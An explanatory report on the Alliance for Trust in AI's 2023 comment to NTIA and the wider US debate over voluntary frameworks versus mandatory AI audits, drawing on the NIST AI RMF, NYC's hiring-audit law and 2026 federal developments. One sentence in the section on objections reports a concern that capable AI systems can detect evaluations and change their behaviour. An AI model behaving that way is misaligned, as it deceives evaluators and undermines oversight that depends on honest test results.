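# The Alliance for Trust in AI's 2023 comment to NTIA on AI accountability

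## What did NTIA ask in 2023, and who was the Alliance for Trust in AI?

The Alliance for Trust in AI is an industry coalition in Washington, DC, with close ties to the law firm Venable. In 2023 it responded to a public consultation on AI accountability by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Accountability here means that those who build or use AI must show why it can be trusted and face consequences if they fail. The Alliance argued that accountability should depend on the risk and context of each use of AI, and that government should build on existing frameworks.

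NTIA is the President's principal adviser on telecommunications and information policy, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal. It cannot write binding rules for AI companies, but it can study a subject, collect views and recommend that Congress or other agencies act. Before 2023 it had worked on data privacy and civil rights, and on the "software bill of materials", a list of the components in a piece of software. It cited that work and its experience running consultations as its grounds for taking up AI.

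### What NTIA asked

NTIA published its request for comment on 13 April 2023. US agencies use these notices to ask the public questions before writing a report or a rule, and NTIA promised a report. Anyone could reply through the government's website for public comments until 12 June, 60 days later.

NTIA asked 34 questions, which it later summarised in the report that followed the consultation, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024). Some were about which checks a company should run before and after deploying a system, and what has to be in place before an evaluation or certificate can support the company's claims. In others, NTIA asked whether different uses of AI call for different policy approaches, what policymakers could learn from regulation in other fields, whether the law should require audits or licences, and what role the federal government should play.

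Much of this falls under AI assurance, NTIA's term for audits, assessments, certifications and similar evidence given to outsiders that an AI system is trustworthy. For example, an auditor might check a hiring tool against discrimination law, and a certifier might then issue a mark that buyers recognise. NTIA expected such evidence to help companies comply with the law and give them a reason to invest in governing their AI properly.

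Assurance is only part of accountability. NTIA cited a definition by Claudio Novelli, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, who treat accountability as a relation between an agent and a forum. The agent has to justify its conduct to the forum, such as a regulator or a court, which supervises, asks questions and passes judgment. On this definition, a company that audits its own model and keeps the results to itself has produced evidence but has not answered to anyone. NTIA similarly argued that disclosure does not make a company accountable unless regulators, courts or customers can act on what they learn.

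NTIA took its list of the attributes of trustworthy AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce Department agency. NIST's list describes a trustworthy system as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, and protective of privacy, with harmful bias managed. NTIA's Federal Register notice also cited the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that 46 countries had adopted, and an inventory of 165 sets of ethical guidelines. The harder problem was how an outsider could tell whether a particular system satisfied any of these principles.

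Companies already had accountability arrangements for cybersecurity and privacy, so NTIA had to explain why AI deserved separate attention, and it relied on NIST's reasoning to do so. The data behind an AI system can change over time and alter how the system works, sometimes without warning. People often use AI in complex settings, which makes failures hard to detect and fix. The risk also depends partly on who operates the system, for what purpose, and among whom. This last point is relevant to the Alliance's comment because it gives some support to the idea that the same model may need close scrutiny in one setting and very little in another.

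NTIA left open whether accountability measures should be voluntary or compulsory. It described its subject as "self-regulatory, regulatory, and other measures and policies", and it cited legal duties that some governments had already created or were considering. Colorado had passed a law in 2021 requiring insurers to test their algorithms for bias. New York City had passed a law on automated hiring tools. The European Union had drafted its AI Act and had decided to require audits of the largest online platforms. A mandate, meaning a legal duty such as a required audit or disclosure, was therefore a real possibility when the Alliance wrote its comment.

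NTIA received more than 1,440 comments and reported that a staff member read each one. Individuals writing for themselves sent about 1,250, and organisations or their representatives sent about 175. Of the organisational comments, roughly 48% came from industry, 37% from nonprofit advocacy groups and 15% from universities and other research bodies. A few elected and other government officials also commented.

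Those percentages put industry at about 84 submissions, including the Alliance's. Industry was the largest group of organisations, at just under half, but it supplied only about 6% of all comments. These figures don't measure public opinion, because commenters chose whether to respond. One comment may also represent more than one company, since a trade association can write for a handful of members or for hundreds.

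### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (the NIST AI RMF) in January 2023, three months before NTIA's request. The framework is a guide for organisations that want to find and reduce the risks of the AI they build or use, and it divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

A bank might want a model to help decide who gets a loan. Under "govern", the bank sets its policies and decides who is responsible for the model; this function applies to all the others. Under "map", staff write down what the model is for, where its data comes from, and whom a wrong decision could hurt. Under "measure", they test it, perhaps by comparing its error rates for different groups of applicants, and keep testing once it is in use. Under "manage", the bank decides what to do about the problems it has found. It might retrain the model,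 limit it to small loans, or drop it.

The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not punish companies that ignore it. NTIA quoted a joint US and EU roadmap from December 2022, in which officials described the framework as "not a compliance mechanism" and as independent of any particular law. They saw this as a strength because AI policy was still changing and organisations differ in how much risk they can accept. But this flexibility also limits what an outsider can conclude when a company says it follows the framework. Two companies could both say so truthfully after very different amounts of testing, and neither would have to show anyone the results.

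### The Alliance for Trust in AI

The Alliance for Trust in AI is separate from two groups with similar names. One is the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023 and which described itself as more than 180 organisations committed to open innovation (AI Alliance, 2025). The other is Thomson Reuters' Trust in AI Alliance, a network of researchers and engineers (So, 2026, *Thomson Reuters forms Trust in AI Alliance network*).

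Most of what is known about the Alliance's organisation comes from its tax return for 2024, which the data site Siviq reproduces in *Alliance for Trust in AI Inc*. The Alliance is a nonprofit corporation under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations and other business leagues. Its stated mission is to pioneer "a cross-sectoral approach to AI trust" by working with companies in different industries on practical measures and policy recommendations.

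The Alliance's exact founding date is unknown, but its accounts point to 2023. The corporation ended that year with net assets of $104,668, exactly its surplus for the year, so it began the year with no net assets. An informal group may have met earlier, but the Alliance seems to have had money of its own for months at most when it answered NTIA.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $110,000 | $187,500 |
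| Expenses | $5,332 | $272,573 |
| Surplus or deficit | $104,668 | −$85,073 |
| Net assets at year's end | $104,668 | $19,595 |

The Alliance spent $272,573 in 2024, of which $251,831, or 92%, went to Venable for legal fees. The two share a street address on Massachusetts Avenue. The Alliance named three unpaid directors, William Bartholomew, Todd Frankel and Terrence Thompson, but did not give their employers. Heather West, also with the title of director, signed the return in July 2025. 4A's, the trade association for US advertising agencies, lists her as Venable's Senior Director for Cyber Security and Privacy Services.

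The Alliance had no paid officers, and nearly all its money went to one firm, Venable. The "legal fees" may well cover more than legal advice. Venable describes its AI practice as a mix of lawyers and consultants, many with experience in government, and advertises its ability to shape AI policy. During 2024 the Alliance took positions on policy, answered government consultations, and ran a blog and webinars on subjects such as technical standards and model weights (the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves). People at Venable are the most likely to have done this work, although the return does not break the fees down.

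It is harder to tell who paid for the comment to NTIA. The Alliance recorded expenses of $5,332 for 2023, which would not buy much of a Washington law firm's time. Consistent with those accounts, Venable may have done the work for little or nothing while the coalition was getting started, or billed for it later, or members' own staff could have written parts of it.

Venable's chairman, Stu Ingis, described the coalition's purpose more fully at a US Senate forum on AI, privacy and liability in November 2023. He had spent three decades building coalitions around the business use of data, and he counted the Alliance among them. In *Statement of Stu Ingis, Chairman of Venable LLP* (2023), he said the Alliance brought together companies that use AI so that they could agree on good practice. It was working on a single set of principles for all industries and on codes of practice that would interpret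 those principles for each sector. A company could then point to its industry's code to show that it was acting responsibly. Ingis also favoured self-regulation more generally, which is relevant to the comment that the Alliance, his firm's client, had filed earlier that year.

The Alliance carried out at least part of its two-layer plan. By 2024 it had what it called consensus principles, under the headings of governance, data, society, safety and implementation. It said they drew on its members' expertise and on "globally recognized frameworks". In its tax filing for that year, the Alliance did not mention finished codes for particular sectors.

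Neither the return nor Ingis's statement names the Alliance's members. The Alliance reported all of its 2024 income as contributions and marked the schedule of contributors as not required. Ingis listed industries ranging from advertising to manufacturing, but he gave a single list for the Alliance and Privacy for America, a coalition that campaigns for a federal privacy law, so it is unclear which industries belonged to which group. The number of members is also uncertain. The Alliance's first-year income of $110,000 could have come from a few companies paying large sums or a larger number paying small ones.

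This gap affects how much weight readers can give the comment. When a trade body with a public membership list files a comment, readers can check whose interests it represents and whether those companies build AI, buy it, or both. The distinction matters because developers, which build models or systems, and deployers, which use them in particular settings, often want accountability duties to fall on each other. Ingis spoke of companies "using AI", which suggests that deployers were well represented, but he also wrote of codes for developers. Readers have to judge the Alliance's arguments on their merits, not on the size or breadth of its membership.

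The coalition continued its policy work after the NTIA consultation. NIST received a comment from it on 2 February 2024, while seeking views on the tasks that President Biden's executive order on AI had assigned to the agency. The coalition's 2024 return, signed in July 2025, does not report a dissolution. Legal 500, a directory that ranks law firms, names the Alliance as a key client of Venable in an undated entry that also mentions the firm's work in Congress for 2025–26.

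It is unclear whether the Alliance is still active in 2026. The directory entry suggests that its relationship with Venable lasted into 2025 or later, but being on a client list is weak evidence of current work. The Alliance was also short of cash at the end of 2024, when it had $54,515, owed $184,920, and was relying on $150,000 that others had not yet paid it.

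## What did the Alliance ask for, and on what grounds?

The text of the Alliance's comment was not available, so its date, signatory, length and detailed recommendations are unknown here, and the risk-based position described at the start is unconfirmed. The closest evidence is what Venable's chairman told the Senate later that year and what two larger trade associations told NTIA. Their statements explain the reasoning behind such a position but do not show whether the Alliance opposed new mandates outright or only preferred existing tools.

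Support for existing frameworks would not have set the Alliance apart from other commenters. BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs self-regulation schemes, analyzed the comments in *Spilling the Tea on AI Accountability*. It reported that industry groups praised the way NIST had worked with outsiders to draft the NIST AI RMF, while civil society groups called the framework a promising first step and wanted further work to build on it. It also reported that all the groups agreed a legal definition of AI should exclude low-risk uses that have long needed no regulation.

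### Ingis's case for self-regulation

Ingis wanted industry to write many of the rules through its sector codes. He told the Senate forum that self-regulation had worked in many fast-moving industries and could adapt as companies' use of AI changes. He meant schemes backed by enforcement bodies, but he named none and gave no evidence of how well any had worked.

He asked for extra care where AI handles personal data or helps decide people's rights or their eligibility for opportunities, and he wanted companies to be open about the data they use. He also said that managing risk according to industry and context was central to President Biden's executive order, the G7's code of conduct and even the EU's AI Act. The EU's draft did scale duties to risk, but it made them legal duties, so a government can accept his point about context and still reject self-regulation.

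Ingis said only that liability should not have "a chilling effect on AI and innovation", and he proposed no cap or exemption. He asked Congress for a federal privacy law that would override state privacy laws, so although he preferred self-regulation, he was open to new legislation, at least on the data that AI depends on. He was speaking as Venable's chairman, and the Alliance's members may not have agreed with all of this.

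### The argument from risk

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), which lobbies for American business, and the Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2023), which represents more than 450 companies, both dated their comments 12 June 2023, the last day of the consultation. The Chamber worked through 27 of NTIA's 34 questions. SIIA concentrated on the last five, which concerned government policy. Their reasoning was broadly the same:

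1. The harm an AI system can do depends on how and where people use it.
2. Checks cost money, so imposing the same ones on every system would hold back useful products and hurt small companies most.
3. Existing laws, sector regulators and the NIST AI RMF already provide many of the tools for dealing with serious risks.
4. Government should therefore concentrate on the riskiest uses and add rules only where it finds gaps.

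The third premise matters most because it is the only one that gives a reason to hold back on new legal duties even for high-risk systems. Supporters of mandates can accept the first premise, which SIIA illustrated by contrasting a spam filter with a system that threatens someone's legal rights or public safety. They can also accept the second and still want those duties.

SIIA pointed out that many American laws apply whatever technology a company uses. For example, employers may not discriminate and lenders may not refuse to lend in whole neighbourhoods, whether or not they use an algorithm. The Chamber likewise cited a joint statement by four federal agencies as evidence that existing laws allow the necessary oversight. But SIIA conceded that gaps remained and that government would need more expertise to apply existing law to AI.

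Both associations also praised compulsory oversight. SIIA thought the Food and Drug Administration had perhaps the most robust process so far for high-risk AI, since the agency must authorise AI-enabled medical devices before companies can sell them. The Chamber pointed to banking, where supervisors examine institutions and try to fix problems before they harm consumers. These are good examples of using existing regulators, but they are weak support for relying on voluntary frameworks, because these regulators have legal powers.

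A risk-based system also needs someone to decide which uses are high-risk, and SIIA noted that the NIST AI RMF does not define the term. SIIA objected to the EU's method of listing categories because a list would include harmless systems along with dangerous ones; not every use of AI in education, for example, is high-risk. SIIA preferred to start from Google's proposed definition, which covers applications with "a material risk of significantly harming people or property" or of endangering access to essential services. Agencies that know each sector would then decide how to apply the definition, and words such as "material" and "significantly" would leave them a great deal of discretion.

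The Chamber wanted risk assessments to focus on specific harm to individuals and recommended the NIST AI RMF as a model for setting thresholds. That focus could miss harms that are small for each person but affect many people. When NTIA asked about such collective risks, the Chamber answered that companies already had strong legal and reputational reasons to avoid harm and should look to frameworks such as NIST's.

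### Audits and disclosure

The two associations differed more over independent evaluation, meaning an audit or test by someone other than the system's developer or deployer. The Chamber expressed "strong apprehensions" about any mandatory third-party audit, arguing that the field still lacked settled standards and enough practitioners. It said that an audit or assessment could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, that developers would pass the cost on to customers, and that some start-ups might merge with other companies or stay out of the market. The Chamber gave no source for its cost estimate and did not say what kind of audit it meant.

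SIIA objected to requiring external audits and government approval before sale for all AI systems alike. It thought self-assessment and greater transparency would be enough for most AI. For high-risk systems, it wanted government to go beyond best practice, possibly with more thorough assessments, transparency reports and audits, and sector agencies would choose the right mix. Some sectors could therefore have compulsory audits. The Chamber made a milder suggestion for higher-risk uses, saying it could be appropriate for the developer to issue a certificate explaining the standards it holds itself to. A buyer could learn those standards from the certificate but would have to trust the developer that the system met them.

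On disclosure, the Chamber suggested short "AI Service Cards" that an ordinary person could understand. Each card would list the type of data used, the AI's purpose and the company's own safeguards. More detailed records, such as data sources and changes to a model over time, would mainly serve internal reviews. The Chamber expected companies to treat much of this material as proprietary and warned that keeping records longer could conflict with privacy laws that require companies to delete data. SIIA also wanted to protect trade secrets, but it supported documentation, risk assessments and transparency measures across the whole life of a system, where appropriate.

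### Developers, deployers and liability

The Chamber wanted to hold accountable whoever is responsible for a problem or able to fix it when it arises. It did not want developers to be able to shift the whole burden to deployers who use a system as instructed. If a hospital buys a tool for sorting patients, for instance, the developer should explain how to use it, test it for bias, train staff and keep enough human oversight. The Chamber said that developers "should be required" to give such instructions, which is unusually firm language for a comment that mostly favours voluntary measures. But in the same answer it asked NTIA for non-binding guidance on how contracts could divide these duties, so it may have had contracts in mind more than legislation.

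SIIA, which represents both developers and deployers, did not divide the duties between them and paid more attention to what accountability means. It asked NTIA to adopt a definition from the US–EU Trade and Technology Council, under which an organisation accounts for its activities, accepts responsibility for them and discloses the results. SIIA read this definition as excluding legal liability and redress for people injured by AI, and said policymakers should address those separately. This is narrower than NTIA's idea of accountability, which includes consequences for those who fail, and a company could meet all its duties under it while the question of compensation remained unresolved.

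The Chamber wanted any law on algorithmic bias to give companies a defence in court if they had tested their own systems and taken active steps to fix the problems. That would give companies a reason to look for bias, since what they found would be less likely to count against them. It could also leave an injured person without a remedy if courts accepted poor tests as adequate.

### New federal laws

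The Chamber wanted Congress to pass a national privacy law before legislating on AI. It argued that AI depends on data and that different privacy rules in 50 states burden businesses and consumers. The law would have to override state laws, as Ingis also proposed. On AI, the Chamber asked Congress to fully fund NIST's work on the framework so that the agency could develop guidance where current law had gaps.

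SIIA was more open to an AI law. It saw possible value in a federal statute that would define high-risk systems, direct named agencies to set requirements for them, and write NIST's advisory role into law. It suggested the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office in the White House as the central office to coordinate the agencies, but worried that the office had too little money and staff. It added that government could do most of this without new legislation.

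SIIA wanted any such statute to override state law, arguing that differing state rules would raise costs and weaken public trust. The effect on states that had already acted on AI would depend on how broadly Congress drew the override and what it replaced their rules with. The Chamber defended state authority in one area, insurance. It pointed out that under the federal McCarran-Ferguson Act, state regulators define unfair discrimination by insurers, and other federal laws may not displace their definitions.

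## Are existing frameworks enough without new mandates?

The evidence doesn't show that existing frameworks are enough or that mandates work well. On average, companies that made voluntary promises to the White House in 2023 published evidence of meeting about half of the points that researchers later checked. New York City began requiring audits of hiring software the same year, but few employers published one.

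The Alliance is said to have proposed building on the NIST AI RMF, which a government could do while still making parts of it compulsory. Other organisations in the same NTIA consultation disagreed about the stronger claim that frameworks, existing law and market pressure together make new legal duties unnecessary.

### Objections filed with NTIA

The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2023) put the burden on companies to demonstrate that their products are safe and effective. The group, whose members came from several sectors and disciplines, asked for policy that would "encourage or require" evaluations before and after release. It was firmest about access, because outsiders cannot properly test a system that its developer keeps closed, and companies often put "no audit" clauses in their terms of use. The group's approach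 was also risk-based, but it wanted government to mandate technical access to AI in high-stakes areas and encourage it elsewhere through tax treatment or purchasing.

The best objection to new mandates is that auditors aren't ready, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told NTIA. The working group conceded much of this. It described the audit market as small and "in its infancy", and said that evaluations could not yet give credible assurance in many settings, partly because highly capable systems can increasingly detect what evaluators are testing and change their behaviour. A company could spend heavily on a compulsory audit and learn little. The group still wanted government to act, fund better methods and consider a board to check auditors' qualifications, like the one that oversees accounting firms. The objection is weaker against the group's case for compulsory access than it would be against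 a case for compulsory audits, because researchers need access to develop better tests.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights called for stronger standards and enforcement in its *Response to NTIA Request for Comment on AI Accountability* (2023). It wanted AI policy to centre on equity and civil rights, and it agreed with NTIA that AI cannot be trustworthy unless someone holds the companies behind it to account.

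Defenders of the status quo, including SIIA, argue that existing law already covers AI. *Public Interest Comment*, by Chilson and Rinehart for the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre at Utah State University, pointed to product liability, anti-discrimination laws and the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. But these laws help most when somebody knows that harm has occurred. A rejected job applicant may not know that software scored her, let alone how it scored other applicants. A duty to test and disclose could supply the evidence needed to enforce existing law.

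Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2023) raised the more basic problem that some AI systems may not do what their sellers claim. They were especially worried about tools used to make decisions about people by predicting their futures, for example in criminal justice or child welfare. They also described "data leakage", in which developers test a model on data they used to train it, which makes the results look better than they should. They had found that it affected hundreds of scientific papers across dozens of disciplines. A company could make the same mistake in good faith while following a sound risk-management process.

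The Princeton researchers proposed that several kinds of outsiders examine a system, each with different access to it. Government could require a standard interface for researchers to query AI systems, and could demand external assessments of the AI it buys. The researchers also supported consensus standards suited to each sector. These resemble the sector codes that Venable's chairman described to the Senate, although the researchers put more weight on outside scrutiny.

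Chilson and Rinehart's main reply was that markets already provide scrutiny. If a product works badly, customers complain, leave bad reviews or switch to a competitor. Companies also buy audits and certificates voluntarily when customers want reassurance. On this view, government should act only after it has identified a specific market failure and shown that its remedy would help, at a cost below the benefit. Otherwise a mandate could do harm in four ways:

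- It could distort the information that customers receive.
- It could burden small companies and reduce competition.
- It could turn companies' attention from their customers to ticking boxes.
- Large companies could shape the rules to protect themselves.

They also doubted that auditors would agree with one another. Some definitions of fairness are incompatible, so a system that passes one test may have to fail another. Even analysts working on the same question can reach very different answers. When 73 research teams used the same survey data to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy, their results ranged from large negative to large positive effects.

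The market argument is most convincing when the buyer can judge the product and suffers if it fails. A business will probably notice if its AI bookkeeping tool gets the sums wrong. In hiring, however, the employer buys the tool but the applicant bears much of the harm, and the employer may never find out that it turned away a good candidate. Chilson and Rinehart acknowledged that markets can fail when buyers know too little or a product affects third parties, but they regarded such failures as exceptions. Many uses considered high-risk, including hiring, lending and child welfare, seem to fall within those exceptions.

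### Evidence on voluntary commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the best test of whether companies keep voluntary promises. Fifteen companies signed eight commitments on safety, security and public trust in 2023, and Apple signed them in 2024. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders try to make its models misbehave. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence. Two people scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76% at first and settled the rest by discussion with the other authors.

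The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The first companies to sign also scored higher than those that joined two months later. The researchers attributed this to the commitments more closely matching the early signatories' existing business practices.

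Results varied even more between commitments. Every company reported what its models could do, which helps sell them. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights, where the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.) The pattern partly supports Chilson and Rinehart, because companies do disclose information that customers want. It also suggests that market demand is less effective at getting companies to disclose information that mainly matters to people other than their customers.

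A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments, because only one of the eight was about public reporting and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some high scores also mean little. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that generate either. The researchers also had no comparison group, so they could not tell whether signing had changed what any company did. They concluded that the White House should have created a way to monitor the promises, and that future commitments should be more specific and open to public verification.

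These findings apply only indirectly to the NIST AI RMF. The White House commitments had named signatories and fairly definite actions, while the framework describes a process that any organisation may adapt. The framework could work better inside a company than a list of promises, since it gives staff a method for finding problems, but it is even harder for outsiders to check whether a company follows it. Wang and colleagues studied companies that mostly build AI, so their scores are weak evidence about the banks, hospitals and employers that deploy it.

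### Evidence from New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose whom to promote. Employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for race and sex bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

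The audits centre on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

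In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for these audits a few months after the law took effect. They had 155 Cornell University students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. After checking the results and contacting employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

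The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have sent notices privately. Many probably decided that the law did not cover them, since it applies only if the software replaces human judgment or carries enough weight in the decision. Two employers could use the same product and only one would need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot tell a violation from an exemption, a situation the researchers called "null compliance." Their sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate could differ in other parts of the job market.

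The published results may be unusually favourable too. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold poor results, which could help someone sue them under federal discrimination law.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later gathered every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in all. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result, since an audit can contain many ratios and counts if only one is below 0.8. The law had therefore made some unflattering information public.

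Much of that information was incomplete. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, which can change the result a great deal. Suppose the tool in the example above also scored 50 people whose sex the employer did not know. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would fall from 40% to 27%, and the impact ratio from 0.8 to 0.53. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, under worst-case assumptions like these, 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. The figure was 28% assuming the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest. They also found audits based on artificial test data, including some in which the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random.

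Part of the trouble was a lack of standards. Cen and Alur (2024) pointed out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules left many choices to the auditor or a future standards body, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Frameworks and technical standards could help settle those choices, so they are useful as part of a mandate as well as a possible alternative to one.

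Enforcement was weak as well. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had examined the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible, even though enforcement depended on complaints. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

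None of these studies measured whether the law reduced discrimination, and they cover a single city and an unusually narrow mandate. They do show that making an audit compulsory achieves little if companies can decide whether the rule applies to them and officials rarely check. A voluntary framework leaves companies with at least as much discretion, so this evidence gives little support for relying on the NIST AI RMF alone and more for writing mandates carefully. Gerchick and colleagues recommended a central public collection of audits, a standard format and tests for bias against more groups.

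City & State NY (2026) reported that a separate state review by the Comptroller also faulted New York City's government for relying on voluntary policies and on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use.

### Federal policy since 2025

The federal government has so far chosen voluntary measures. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main order on AI, which Wang and colleagues classify as a mandatory measure. The companies' 2023 commitments remained in place. In 2024 NTIA recommended that government require independent evaluations of high-risk AI, but no general federal requirement existed by December 2026.

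In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a new White House accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president used the launch to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

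The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by then.

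These promises are easier to check than many of those from 2023, since a company will either have hired an auditor by 31 December or not. But Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Five of the six companies also signed the 2023 commitments, and their scores in the later study ranged from 50% for Nvidia to 83% for OpenAI. It is too early to know whether they will do better this time.

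Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to Senate leaders to ask for mandatory, independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

Congress has been slow to act. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). One early proposal, the FRONTIER Act, combined a mandate with the risk-based approach that industry favours. Its duties, including independent audits, would vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

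*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised version of that bill with two newer ones. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
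| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Government safety standards before internal or public use |

The first two bills would depend on a supply of competent outside testers, which the AI Policy and Governance Working Group thought was lacking in 2023. The SAFE AI Act would depend less on that market, but most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect. All three bills are about the most advanced models, so even if Congress passed one, it would still have to decide whether a bank or an employer using more ordinary AI also needs new duties.
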